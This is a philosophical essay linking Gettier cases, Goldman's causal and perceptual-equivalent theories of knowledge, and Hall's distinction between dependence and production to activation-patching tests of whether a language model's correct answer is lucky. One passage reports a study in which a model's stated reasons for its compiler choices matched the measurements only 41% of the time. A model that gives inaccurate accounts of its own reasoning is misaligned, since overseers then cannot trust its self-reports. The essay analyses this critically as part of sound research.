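# Dependence, production and luck: what interventions on a model's internals show about whether it knows

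## Lucky true answers and the states inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. One of its main methods is intervention, in which a researcher changes some of the numbers inside a running model and watches whether the answer changes. When the answer changes as predicted, researchers often conclude that the model used the right information and not a shortcut. Philosophers have long asked a similar question about people. A person can believe something true and still not know it, because the belief is true by accident, and since the 1960s much of the theory of knowledge has tried to say what rules out such accidents. In 1967 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that the fact itself must have a suitable causal connection to the belief. Whether an intervention can show that a model meets a requirement like Goldman's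 depends on what "cause" means, and philosophers use that word in more than one sense.

### True, justified and still not knowledge

On a familiar account of knowledge, a person knows something when it is true, they believe it, and they have good reason to believe it. Edmund Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued against this account with two invented cases. He relied on two assumptions that are hard to reject. Good reasons can sometimes support a false belief, and if they support one belief, they also support whatever the believer correctly deduces from it.

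In one case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. This is true, but only because Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. Smith has good reasons for his true belief, but he still does not know it, since he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket rather than the ones in his own that make it true.

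The other case works the same way. Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford, picks a city at random, and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones's car turns out to be a rental. Smith has no idea where Brown is, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, a survey of the debate that followed, reports that nearly every philosopher who has considered the Ford case denies that Smith knows, though they agree much less about why. A rule that knowledge cannot rest on false premises would explain the Ford case, but not a case from Brian Skyrms that the survey describes. Pete strikes a match of a brand that has always lit before. This match is defective, and friction could never light it, but a burst of radiation sets it alight just as he strikes. All of Pete's evidence is true, and so is his belief that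 the match will light, but he is right only by luck.

### Which kind of luck does the damage

Duncan Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, treats the problem as a search for an anti-luck condition, a requirement that, added to true belief, keeps beliefs that are true by accident from counting as knowledge. Good reasons were supposed to rule out such beliefs, but Gettier's cases show that a belief held for good reasons can still be true by accident.

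The condition can't exclude every kind of luck, though. If a bank robber's mask slips for a second and the teller recognizes the bank president, she is lucky to have seen his face, but she certainly knows who the robber is. Pritchard's explanation is that she was lucky to get the evidence, but given that evidence, her belief could not easily have been false. Smith's belief, by contrast, would have been false if he had had the same evidence but one fewer coin in his own pocket.

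Whether a belief is true by luck seems to depend on how little would have had to be different for it to be false, and not just on the odds. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, describes Lottie, who holds a ticket in a lottery that has already taken place. She hasn't heard the result, but she reflects on the odds and concludes, correctly, that she has lost. Most people would say she doesn't know it yet. She could come to know it by reading the result in a reliable newspaper, even though a misprint is more likely than a win. For her to be wrong about the lottery, only a few balls would have had to fall another way. Pritchard contrasts her with Ernie, who drops a rubbish bag down the chute in his block of flats and a few minutes later believes, without having seen it arrive, that it is in the basement. If the chute is in good order, a good deal would have had to be different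 for the bag not to get there, and we happily say that he knows.

Where luck does destroy knowledge, philosophers distinguish luck that breaks the link between fact and belief from luck in the surroundings. Carter and Pritchard illustrate the difference in *Knowledge-How and Epistemic Luck*. Someone looks into a field, sees what looks like a sheep, and believes that there is a sheep in the field. In one version, she is looking at a big hairy dog, and a real sheep is hidden behind it. Her belief is true, but the sheep that makes it true has nothing to do with why she holds it. Carter and Pritchard call this intervening luck, and Gettier's own cases are examples of it. In the other version, she is looking at a real sheep, but the area is full of sheep-shaped objects that would have fooled her. The sheep she sees makes her belief true, but she could very easily have been wrong. This is environmental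 luck.

In *The causal theory of knowledge revisited*, de Grefte and Gebharter (2021) give a version of the best-known example of environmental luck, the barn case. Henry drives into a village with one real barn and 79 fakes that look just like it from the road, and he happens to look at the real one. As they point out, a causal requirement easily explains why Smith doesn't know, since his belief has no causal connection to the coins in his own pocket. It has much more trouble with Henry, because the real barn does cause his belief.

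It is less certain that Henry lacks knowledge than that Smith does. Ryusuke Murata (2024), in *Epistemic luck in Goldman cases*, argues that environmental luck does not undermine knowledge in the way intervening luck does. Carter and Pritchard think environmental luck does undermine knowledge, but that it can leave other achievements, such as understanding, intact. Suppose a man's house burns down and a genuine fire officer tells him that faulty wiring was the cause. The officer is in a crowd of people dressed as fire officers for a party. On their view, the man doesn't know that faulty wiring caused the fire, because he could easily have asked an impostor, but he does understand why his house burned down. An anti-luck condition that counts Smith as knowing therefore fails, but it is debatable whether counting Henry as knowing is a mistake.

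### What happens inside the model

A language model takes in text and continues it, one piece at a time. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers. Those lists then pass through a series of processing steps called layers. At each token's position the model keeps a running sum. Every layer reads the sum as it stands, computes something from it, and adds the result. If x₀ is the list of numbers a position starts with, and fₖ is the computation in layer k, then

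xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + fₖ(xₖ₋₁),

so that after the last layer the sum holds the starting list plus everything that all the layers have added. The formula leaves out one thing. Part of each layer, called attention, also reads the running sums at earlier positions, which is how a word near the top of a document can affect an answer many lines later.

After the last layer, the model turns the running sum at the final position into a score for every token it could produce next. A higher score means a higher probability, so if "open" scores higher than "closed", the model will usually answer "open". Researchers often track the gap between two scores because it can change while the answer stays the same.

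The difference between a model's weights and its activations matters for questions about knowledge. Weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training sets them, and they then stay fixed from one text to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes at a given place in a given run, so they change with every text. They include the running sums and each layer's contribution to those sums. What a model has picked up about bridges in general is in its weights, but anything it has picked up from this morning's report about one bridge can only be in its activations.

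A researcher with full access to a model can record and overwrite any of its activations. She can therefore replace one intermediate state, leave the rest of the model alone, and see what answer comes out, which nobody can do with Smith. Researchers call this patching.

### What stands in for belief

Smith, Lottie and Henry have beliefs, but people disagree about whether a language model does, so a test of a model needs a stand-in for belief. One candidate is a stable answer, which stays the same when the wording of the question or the text around it changes. Another is an internal state, meaning an activation or group of activations that carries a piece of information and leads the model to give its answer. Stability is easier to check, but two models can give equally stable answers for different reasons, so the internal state is more useful for questions about luck.

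*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests belief in a purely predictive sense and finds that descriptions of a model's beliefs help to forecast what it does. The paper leaves open whether a belief must also rest on a particular kind of internal state, and it concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further and argues that a wide range of philosophical theories imply that language agents can have beliefs and desires. But a language agent is a program built around a language model, and the argument relies heavily on the plain English sentences in which the program stores its beliefs and plans. The paper also grants that some theorists may reject its conclusion because the inner workings of such a system differ so much from ours.

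If language models have no beliefs, they have no knowledge either, and satisfying an anti-luck condition would not change that. But even without settling whether they have beliefs, we can ask whether the state behind a correct answer is connected to the fact in the way a belief would need to be to count as knowledge.

### A report about a bridge

Suppose a model reads a short report about a bridge. The report has "Tuesday" at the top, some remarks about wind and traffic, and the line "Status: open", which the bridge operator typed after looking at the barriers. The bridge is usually open on weekdays. Someone asks the model whether the bridge is open, and it correctly answers "open".

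The answer alone doesn't show how the model produced it. An internal state may carry the status line's content and raise the score for "open". Or the word "Tuesday", together with a general pattern in the weights, may raise the score, and the model would have answered "open" even if the status line had read "closed". In that case the operator's check of the barriers had no effect on the answer.

An answer based on the weekday is less clearly lucky than Smith's, since the weekday is at least some guide to whether the bridge is open. If a repair crew can shut the bridge on any morning at an hour's notice, the model is in Lottie's position, because the odds favour its answer but it could very easily have been wrong. If a weekday closure takes months of planning, the model looks more like Ernie. A model that uses the status line can also be right by luck. Suppose the operator's office has sent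 out dozens of reports with status lines copied from last week, and the model happens to have read the one that somebody checked. It used the right line in the right way but, like Henry, it could easily have been wrong.

The example has two causal links. The fact-to-state link runs from the bridge, through the operator and the status line, to a state inside the model. The state-to-answer link runs from that state to the word "open". If either link broke, the answer would have no causal connection to the bridge by this route, even if it were correct.

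Some authors already describe models in terms of luck. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, asked a language model to speed up programs by choosing among 12 compiler instructions and to explain each time why its choice would help. The choices improved performance 72% of the time, but the stated reasons matched the measurements only 41% of the time. On one test program, the model predicted that its change would work by reducing cache misses (when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory). The program ran at most about 1.3% faster, and the cache miss rate hardly changed from 22.2%. Chacón Sartori calls this pattern epistemic luck and compares it to Gettier's cases.

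The comparison is looser than it looks. He warns that his measure of whether a reason was right may be off by 10 to 15 percentage points, though an error of that size would not eliminate a 31-point gap. The bigger difficulty is that he attributes the successful choices to sound rules of thumb about compilers that the model learned in training. Success that comes from a sound rule of thumb isn't an accident, even when the reason given is wrong; many skilled people can't explain what they do. The experiment does show that a model's stated reason is a poor guide to how it succeeded, because that reason is itself just more output. A model could cite the status line correctly even though its answer had depended entirely on the weekday.

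Patching is appealing because it bypasses the model's reports about itself and acts directly on the state. If replacing the state changes "open" to "closed", the answer depended on that state, since a different state would have meant a different answer. Philosophers distinguish this kind of dependence from production, in which a cause helps to bring about its effect through a connected chain of events. When a model passes such a test, does that show dependence, production or both? And which of them does an anti-luck condition require between the fact and the belief?

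## Goldman's requirement that the fact cause the belief

Smith's belief about the Ford and Barcelona is true only because of where Brown is, which had nothing to do with how Smith came to hold it. Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, thought that this missing connection was the reason Smith doesn't know. If Smith had formed his belief after reading a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, we might say that he knew. Goldman therefore proposed that

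S knows that p if and only if the fact that p has an appropriate causal connection to S's believing that p.

Goldman never defined "appropriate" but listed the processes that count: perception, memory, chains of events that the believer correctly works out by inference, and combinations of these. He deliberately left the list open, and was willing to consider adding a causal process behind extrasensory perception if conclusive evidence for one turned up.

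### How a fact reaches a belief

Perception is the simplest case. Suppose a vase stands in front of someone, but a hologram of a different vase blocks her view of it. She correctly believes that there is a vase in front of her, but the real vase played no part in causing that belief, so she doesn't see that it is there. If somebody with a clear view told her about the vase, she could know it was there without seeing it. Goldman thought that describing the process of seeing in detail was a job for science, and that philosophers could pick out the right process by pointing to ordinary examples.

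Similarly, a person remembers a fact only if her earlier belief is a cause of her present one. Someone who forgets a fact, hears it again from a friend and then has an artificially induced feeling of remembering it does not remember it, because her original belief had no effect on her present one. Memory can also preserve knowledge after a person has forgotten the reasons for it. Goldman knew that Lincoln was born in 1809 and supposed that he had once read it in an encyclopedia, but he no longer remembered where he had learned it. One popular version of the traditional account requires a person to be able to give reasons for what they know. Goldman dropped that requirement, so his theory is looser than the traditional account in this respect, though stricter in others.

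The causal chain is longer with testimony. A witness sees that something is so. This causes her to believe it, and her belief causes her to say it. A listener hears her, infers that she believes what she says, and infers from this that it is true. A person reading the bridge report would be in the listener's position, and the operator would be the witness.

When a belief rests on inference, Goldman required more than a causal chain from the fact to the belief. The believer must also correctly reconstruct all the important links in the chain and have good grounds for each step. Goldman admitted in a footnote that it is hard to say in general which links are important. In one of his examples, a reporter observes an event and files an accurate story, but a printing error inserts the word "not". A reader overlooks the "not" and so believes what the reporter originally wrote. A continuous causal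 chain runs from the event to the reader's true belief, but he doesn't know, because two mistakes happened to cancel out. Goldman explains that the reader is wrong about how the evidence came about, since he thinks the newspaper printed the correct statement.

A language model could be right about the bridge in much the same way. Suppose the operator types "closed" by mistake when the bridge is open, and a fault in the model makes it process the word as if it were "open". Replacing the resulting internal state would still change the answer. A causal connection is therefore not enough by itself on Goldman's theory, even setting aside what kind he meant.

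### When the fact and the belief share a cause

Goldman also allowed for knowledge when the fact and the belief have a common cause. Suppose that on Sunday a man tells a friend that he intends to go downtown on Monday. She believes him, and on Monday he goes. Goldman thought that if anyone can know about the future, she knew on Sunday that he would go. His trip can't have caused her belief, because it hadn't happened yet. His intention caused both the trip and, through what he told her, the belief. Goldman called cases like this Pattern 2, and cases in which the fact causes the belief Pattern 1.

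The link between the intention and the trip matters. In a variation, the man changes his mind after talking to his friend, but on Monday kidnappers force him downtown at gunpoint. His friend's belief is still true, and his intention still caused it. But she didn't know that he would go, because his intention did not cause the trip.

This pattern lets Goldman explain a case that troubles a rival theory. Michael Clark had proposed that a person knows something only if every belief in their chain of reasons is true. John Turk Saunders and Narayan Champawat replied with an example. Yesterday a reliable friend told Smith, correctly, that Jones had always owned a Ford. Today Jones sold it, bought a Volkswagen, and an hour later won another Ford in a raffle. Smith believes that Jones owns a Ford, and both his belief and his stated reasons are true, but he doesn't know it. On Goldman's theory, this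 is because Jones's owning a Ford until yesterday did not cause him to own one now. The case of Pete's match can be explained similarly. Pete expected a flame because of his experience with the brand, but the flame came from unrelated radiation.

### The lava case

Goldman's best-known example of a broken chain is about a volcano. Someone sees solidified lava around the countryside and concludes that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. If the lava came from the eruption and stayed where it was, she knows that the mountain erupted. The chain is

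eruption → lava in the countryside → belief that there is lava → belief that the mountain erupted.

Now suppose that after the eruption a man removes all the lava. A century later another man, who has never heard of the eruption, puts lava there to make it look as if there had been a volcano. She sees this lava and draws the same conclusion. Her belief is true and her reasons are as good as before, but Goldman says that she doesn't know, because the eruption is not a cause of her belief.

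We can't tell from the example whether Goldman had dependence or production in mind. If the mountain had never erupted, the second man would still have put his lava there and she would still have believed in an eruption, so her belief doesn't depend on the eruption. The eruption didn't help to produce her belief either, because the first man took away the lava it produced and the lava she saw came from somewhere else. She would therefore lack knowledge under a theory that required only dependence, and also under one that required only production.

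The difference between a causal connection and a correct reconstruction is clearer if we change the second man's motives. Suppose he had read an old chronicle of the eruption and put lava back where the chronicle described it. Then the eruption led to the chronicle, the chronicle to the lava, and the lava to her belief. If he would have done nothing without the chronicle, her belief also depends on the eruption, so both kinds of causal connection are in place. But she still has the history of the lava wrong, since she thinks it has been there ever since the eruption. On Goldman's theory, whether she knows depends on whether the man's intervention counts as an important link. It probably does, but Goldman's footnote leaves room for doubt.

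### What Goldman means by "cause"

Goldman gave no analysis of causation, and he wrote decades before Ned Hall separated dependence from production as two notions of causation. In a footnote, he says only that a cause, together with other events or states, "leads to" or "results in" its effect. These words, and his talk of continuous chains, suggest production.

In another footnote, Goldman describes a man who has long believed that there is a lake in a certain place, for reasons unconnected with the lake. When the man goes there and sees it, Goldman says, the lake becomes a cause of his belief, like a fifth leg under a table that four legs already hold up. The comparison isn't exact, because if there had been no lake the man would presumably have seen dry ground and changed his mind. But the table would have stayed up without the fifth leg, and Goldman still calls the leg a cause of its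 staying up, so he did not mean simple dependence by "cause".

Production is harder to fit to Goldman's common-cause pattern. A trip on Monday can't help to produce a belief on Sunday, so if knowledge required the fact to produce the belief, the friend couldn't know about the trip. Her belief doesn't depend on the trip either, because she would have believed the same thing on Sunday if a burst pipe had kept the man at home on Monday. The production reading works only in a weaker form, in which each causal link is productive but the links don't all have to run from the fact to the belief. The man's intention produced both the trip and the belief, and those two chains together make up the connection.

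Some of the connections Goldman allows include links that aren't productive. He wanted his theory to cover general facts, such as the fact that all men are mortal, and it is hard to see how such a fact could produce anything. He therefore adopted the principle that if x is logically related to y, and y is a cause of z, then x is a cause of z. Someone who has seen John, George and Oscar die can infer that all men are mortal. Their deaths caused her belief, and the general fact is logically related to their deaths, so it counts as a cause of her belief too.

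The principle is very permissive. Suppose it is raining and Caesar had an odd number of hairs. If the rain causes someone to believe that it is raining, then the combined fact also counts as a cause of her belief, because it is logically related to the rain. She couldn't know the combined fact by looking out of the window. Goldman can agree, but only because she has no good grounds for the part about Caesar, since the causal requirement does not rule out such knowledge.

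Goldman's account needs an even broader sense of "cause" to cover a person's knowledge of their own pain. He thought that being in pain and believing that one is in pain might hardly be distinct, in which case neither could cause the other. He suggested treating identity as a limiting case of a causal connection, just as zero is a limiting case of a number.

Goldman's wording and the table example therefore favor production for ordinary links between events, but his full requirement does not demand that the fact produce the belief. Later defenders of the theory have had to choose a notion of causation. An unsigned paper, *A Makeover of the Pure Causal Theory of Knowledge*, uses Christopher Hitchcock's account, on which a cause makes a difference to its effect along at least one route when the other routes are held fixed. De Grefte and Gebharter use an account that defines causes by what would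 happen under interventions. Both accounts are refined versions of dependence.

### Fake barns and perceptual equivalents

Goldman gave the theory up nine years later. *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976) introduced the original version of Henry and the barn. In it, the fakes are papier-mâché barn fronts. Henry has excellent eyesight and plenty of time to look. He has just entered the district and hasn't come across any of the fakes yet.

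Henry knows according to the 1967 theory, since he sees a real barn, but Goldman thought that we are strongly inclined to say Henry doesn't know once we hear about the fakes. Goldman concluded that his "old causal analysis cannot handle the problem" and dropped the requirement that the belief have a causal connection to the fact.

He proposed instead that a person who knows something must be able to tell their actual situation from relevant situations in which their belief would be false. Suppose Sam sees Judy in the street and correctly believes that she is Judy. Judy has an identical twin, Trudy, whom he might well have met instead. If he would have taken Trudy for Judy, he is right by accident and doesn't know that the woman is Judy.

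Goldman first tried to put this as a simple condition that there be no relevant alternative in which the belief is false and the person would still hold it. He found this too strict. In his example, Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes he is looking at a dog. Wolves also visit the field, and Oscar would mistake a wolf for a dog. This doesn't show that he can't recognize a dachshund as a dog, because a wolf would lead him to the same belief through a quite different appearance.

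To solve the problem, Goldman introduced what he called a perceptual equivalent. Take a person who sees an object and, because of how it looks, believes that it has some property F. Another possible situation is a perceptual equivalent of the actual one if it meets two conditions:

- It would give the person a visual experience that would also lead them to believe that the object in front of them is F.
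- That experience would not differ from the actual one in any respect that is causally relevant to the belief.

The two experiences don't have to be identical. Trudy's eyebrows may be shaped differently from Judy's, and Sam's experience may even reflect the difference. But if he doesn't use eyebrow shape to recognize Judy, meeting Trudy is still a perceptual equivalent of meeting Judy. The wolf is not a perceptual equivalent of the dachshund, because Oscar's belief about the dachshund relies on its long body, small size and droopy ears.

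On the new theory, a person knows by perception that an object is F if the object is F and causes their visual experience, that experience causes their belief, and there is no relevant perceptual equivalent in which the object is not F. Henry fails the last condition because a barn front at the same spot would have looked the same to him and led him to the same belief.

Goldman also required the tendency to form the belief to have an appropriate origin. He added this requirement because of a case in which Sam, who could never tell the twins apart, falls and hits his head. From then on, without realizing it, Sam identifies a woman as Judy only if she has a mole over her left eye. By coincidence, Judy develops such a mole that day. Sam can now tell the twins apart, but Goldman doubted that Sam knows it is Judy when he sees her. Goldman admitted that the requirement was vague and that he could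 identify the problem but not solve it.

Goldman's 1976 theory still requires the object to cause the experience, but it doesn't require the fact that the object is F to do so. In a footnote, Goldman gives the example of a dog. The molecules on the dog's surface reflect the light, and it is doubtful that its being a dog does. Something that isn't a dog could have the same surface on one side. De Grefte and Gebharter's summary of the theory makes the object's being F a cause of the belief, a requirement Goldman explicitly rejected.

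Production can't explain why Henry would know in an ordinary district but not in this one, because in both places a real barn produces his belief in the same way. Dependence can explain it, but only if we choose the right comparison. Henry would not have believed there was a barn on the site if it had been empty, but he would have if a fake had stood there. The fakes elsewhere in the district make the comparison with a fake seem relevant, but Goldman had no rule for when an alternative is relevant. He asked whether it would matter if the only fakes were in Sweden, or if the district had once had a single fake that was now gone. He was inclined to think that the meaning of "know" doesn't settle such questions and that the answer depends partly on what the speaker has in mind, but he left the matter open.

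### The dispute over Henry

Many philosophers have accepted Goldman's verdict on Henry, but William Lycan has disagreed, and Murata has argued that Henry's kind of luck doesn't prevent knowledge. Tamar Gendler and John Hawthorne argued that the concept of knowledge never supported a stable verdict that Henry doesn't know he is seeing a barn.

Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues (2014), in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, gave a story to 234 ordinary people recruited in New Brunswick and in New York City parks. In it, Gerald drives through an area where a tornado has destroyed most of the buildings and the townspeople have replaced them with house fronts. He points at a cow and at a real house that survived. Some participants read that he hadn't yet passed any fake houses, and others that he had passed many. On a scale from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows"), some people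 rated whether Gerald knew that he had seen a cow, and others whether he knew that he had seen a house. The researchers kept the 169 people who correctly answered that Gerald believed he had seen the object and that he really had.

| | No fakes passed yet | Many fakes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 5.05 | 5.19 |
| House | 4.11 | 4.51 |

People were less willing to say that Gerald knew about the house than about the cow, but their average answers for the house were still above the midpoint of 3. The number of fakes he had already passed made no significant difference. Participants over 30 gave the house an average of 3.64, compared with 4.89 for younger ones, so older people seemed closer to Goldman's view.

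The age difference has not replicated. Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021), in *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, gave the version with many fakes to 428 people online and analyzed 395 answers. They found no effect of age, and neither had three earlier replication attempts. Of their respondents, 65.8% said that Gerald knew he had seen a house (72.2% of the women and 59.8% of the men). Adding a picture of the scene to the text didn't change the result.

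People's answers do not establish that Henry knows. Bergenholtz and colleagues also found that people who seemed to think knowledge depends on how things seem to the believer were more likely to say that Gerald knew, so some of the answers may reflect Gerald's confidence. Wording and context can matter too. Jennifer Wright found that only a minority attributed knowledge in a fake-barn case when it followed a clear case of knowledge or ignorance. Colaço and colleagues suggest that this may be because every barn but one in her story was fake, which made the luck more obvious.

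Even so, the results count against Goldman's argument more than they would against some others, because he relied on what "we" would say and wanted to describe what "know" means. If most people think Henry knows, the barn case is a weak reason to abandon the 1967 theory. But if Henry doesn't know, an anti-luck condition must require more than an intact causal chain, and Goldman's condition on perceptual equivalents is one candidate.

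### What the two theories cover

Goldman meant the 1967 theory to apply only to empirical facts. He thought the traditional account, true belief with good reasons, was adequate for everything else. As de Grefte and Gebharter point out, a causal theory can apply only to things that stand in causal relations, and mathematical facts don't seem to. If a model correctly multiplies two numbers, we can't use the theory to decide whether its answer was lucky.

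The 1976 theory is narrower still. It covers only beliefs that people form directly through perception, without inference, about the non-relational properties of physical objects. It doesn't cover someone who learns from a written report that a bridge is open. Goldman did think its main idea helps to explain how we talk about machines. We are tempted to say that an automatic door with an electric eye "knows" you are coming, which he regarded as a metaphor. He thought we are tempted to say this because the door reliably distinguishes between something being in front of it and nothing being there. It would be much odder to say that the door has good reasons for thinking you are coming.

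Goldman also separated what knowledge is from how to find out whether somebody has it. In 1967 he accepted that it may be difficult or even impossible to discover whether a particular belief has the right causal connection to the fact. With a language model, a researcher can at least intervene on the part of that connection inside the network.

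## Two notions of causing: dependence and production

Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) distinguishes dependence from production. One event depends on another, separate event if the first would not have happened without the second, and one event produces another if it helps to bring it about. Usually both hold at once, which may be why we rarely notice that they differ. In Goldman's lava case, the belief had neither connection to the eruption, so to tell the two apart we need cases in which only one holds. Hall built his argument on two such cases.

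Hall uses the word "cause" broadly. If lightning sets a forest on fire, we normally call the lightning the cause, but he counts the oxygen in the air and the dry wood as causes too. He is also interested in particular events, not general tendencies. Heavy rain doesn't generally start forest fires, but a particular spell of rain may still have been a cause of a particular fire. Philosophers call a cause of a particular event an actual cause.

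### Five claims that don't fit together

Hall begins with five claims about causes, each of which many people find plausible:

- Transitivity: if one event causes a second, and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third.
- Locality: an unbroken chain of intermediate causes, running through space and time, links every cause to its effect.
- Intrinsicness: whether a process is causal depends on what the process itself is like, together with the laws of nature, and not on its surroundings.
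- Dependence: if an event depends on another, separate event, then the other event is a cause of it.
- Omissions: the failure of an event to occur can be a cause, and it can be an effect.

He argues that no single relation can fit all five. Dependence conflicts with Transitivity, with Locality and with Intrinsicness, and so does Omissions.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Suzy and Billy, both expert throwers, each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy throws a split second before Billy. Her rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the shattering.

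But the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw. Hall tests for dependence by changing the world at the moment of the supposed cause, just enough to remove it, and letting the laws of nature run forward. If we remove Suzy's throw, Billy's rock breaks the bottle anyway. This is a case of preemption, in which one cause brings about the effect and a backup would have done so otherwise.

David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory of causation as dependence, tried to handle preemption with chains of dependence. Suppose Billy would throw only if Suzy didn't. Once her rock is in the air, Billy won't throw, so the shattering depends on the rock's flight, and the flight depends on her throw. If Transitivity holds, her throw is therefore a cause of the shattering. But this doesn't help when Billy has thrown too, because the bottle would still break if we removed Suzy's rock at any point along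 its path.

Another idea is that without Suzy the bottle would have broken slightly later or in a slightly different way, so her throw made a difference to the details. In Steve Yablo's version, however, Billy throws a Smart Rock, with sensors, an engine and instructions to make the bottle shatter exactly when and how it actually does. The Smart Rock never has to act, because Suzy's throw is perfect. Her throw makes no difference even to the details, but she still broke the bottle.

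Hall considers two natural answers to why her throw is the cause. The first is that an unbroken path leads from her hand to the bottle, and none leads there from Billy's. The second is that her throw and the rock's flight are just as they would have been if Billy had stayed at home. In that case she would clearly have broken the bottle, and his presence shouldn't change what her rock does. The first answer relies on Locality and the second on Intrinsicness, so a theory of causation as dependence seems to need both claims, as well as Transitivity, to get cases of preemption right.

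### The escort

In the other story, Suzy is flying a bomber to her target, and Billy is escorting her in a fighter plane. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot, and Suzy bombs the target as planned. If Billy hadn't fired, the enemy would have shot Suzy down before she could bomb the target. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevented something that would have prevented the bombing.

The bombing depends on Billy's shot, so by Dependence the shot is a cause of it. But if the fight takes place hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never notices it, there is no chain of events from Billy's gun to her plane, and Locality requires one. We might try to fill the gap with things that didn't happen, such as Enemy's not approaching and not firing. Hall replies that if these omissions are located anywhere, they are where Enemy would have flown. Suzy might have swerved if he had come after her, so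 the omissions need not touch the path she actually took.

The conflict with Intrinsicness is subtler. Suppose Enemy had no plan to attack Suzy when Billy shot him, but his base would soon have radioed him an order to shoot down the nearest suitable target. Now suppose instead that the base would have ordered him home. Suzy's flight, Billy's shot and the burning plane could be identical in both cases, so Intrinsicness implies that whatever causes the bombing in one case should cause it in the other. Yet the bombing depends on Billy's shot only if the base would have ordered an attack. We could avoid the conflict by counting the intentions of Enemy's commanders among the causes of the bombing, but Hall thinks that would be ridiculous.

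Transitivity leads to an even stranger result. Enemy's alarm clock went off that morning. If it hadn't, he would have overslept, and Billy would have had nobody to shoot at. Billy's shot therefore depends on the alarm, and the bombing depends on Billy's shot. If dependence is enough for causing, and a cause of an event's cause is also a cause of the event, then the alarm clock helped to cause the bombing. But it only helped to create a threat to the bombing, which Billy then removed.

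Omissions raise the same problem. If any absence is a cause, Enemy's absence from Suzy's route is a cause of the bombing, but again nothing links it to her plane. In one variation, Enemy's commanders have no interest in Suzy until Billy shoots Enemy down. Outraged, they order every available fighter to attack her, but Enemy's was the only one in the area. His absence saved the mission, and Billy's shot caused his absence, so by Transitivity the shot caused the bombing, though it only provoked a threat and at the same time made that threat harmless.

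### Hall's way out

Hall keeps all five claims. He thinks Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness are true of production, and Dependence and Omissions are true of dependence. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, but the shattering didn't depend on it. The bombing depended on Billy's shot, but the shot didn't help produce it.

The distinction also helps with an older puzzle from Jonathan Bennett. Heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and in June lightning burns it down. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May and there would have been no June fire. Hall can explain why the rain seems to matter and why it still sounds absurd to say that it caused the fire. The fire depended on the rain, but the rain did nothing to produce it.

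Hall acknowledges that even if the claims conflict as he says, it doesn't follow that they divide neatly into these two groups, so he adopts the grouping as the simplest working hypothesis. He also doesn't mind if people speak of two kinds of causation instead of two concepts, and borrows Tim Maudlin's comparison with motherhood. A woman can be a child's mother by supplying its DNA, carrying it or bringing it up. We may not know whether that makes three concepts of motherhood, but we would be foolish to look for one definition that treats them all alike.

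### An analysis of production

Dependence is easy to define, but production is harder. Hall's proposal begins with sets of events that all happen at one time. Such a set is sufficient for a later event if that event would still have followed, by the laws of nature, had only the events in the set occurred at that time. A sufficient set is minimally sufficient if leaving out any one event would make it insufficient.

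If there is exactly one minimally sufficient set at a given time, that suggests nothing in the surroundings is interfering, and Hall takes its members to be the producers of the effect at that time. He then traces the effect back moment by moment, requiring each earlier set to contain exactly the events that produced the members of the later set. Without this requirement, an earlier event might seem to help produce the effect without acting through anything in between.

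In the story of the bottle, the surroundings do interfere. While both rocks are in the air, either one is enough to break the bottle, so there are two minimally sufficient sets. Hall therefore looks for a clean case with the same laws and a matching process. If Billy had stayed at home, Suzy's throw and her rock's flight would have belonged to the only minimally sufficient sets. The actual throw and flight match these, so they are producers too. Billy's throw has no such match, because in a clean case where he breaks the bottle his rock hits it, and in the actual case his rock hits nothing. Production in general is a chain of such steps, so it is transitive.

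The escort story has only one minimally sufficient set at the time of the shot, containing Suzy's flight and whatever else the bombing needs. Billy's shot is not in the set, even though the mission would have failed without it, because if only the events in the set had been happening at that moment, there would have been no Enemy to stop.

Omissions can't produce anything on this analysis. The test is what would follow if the events in the set occurred and no others did. If we treated absences as events, we would also have to remove every absence outside the set, and removing the absence of a kiss means adding a kiss. The sets can therefore contain only things that happen. Hall also shows that nothing can produce an omission, on the modest assumption that a world in which nothing is happening stays that way. An absence would then follow even from an empty set of events, so no event is needed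 to bring it about.

Someone who hasn't received a notice that a bridge is closed may conclude from this that it is open. Her belief may well depend on the absence of a notice, but on Hall's analysis that absence can't have helped to produce it.

Hall points out that his analysis of production assumes deterministic laws, with no causes acting backward in time or across a gap in time. He also notes that it relies on matches that are never perfect, since Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's, but he doesn't explain in this paper how close a match must be. He is much more confident that production and dependence differ than that he has analyzed production correctly.

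### Marks and conserved quantities

Another way to explain production is to look for a physical process between cause and effect. Kistler (2025) traces this idea through several versions in *Metaphysics of Causation*. Hans Reichenbach imagined a rotating spotlight that throws a spot on a distant wall. The spot seems to travel along the wall, but its position at one moment doesn't cause its position at the next, because the lamp produces each one separately. If the wall were far enough away and the lamp turned fast enough, the spot could move faster than light.

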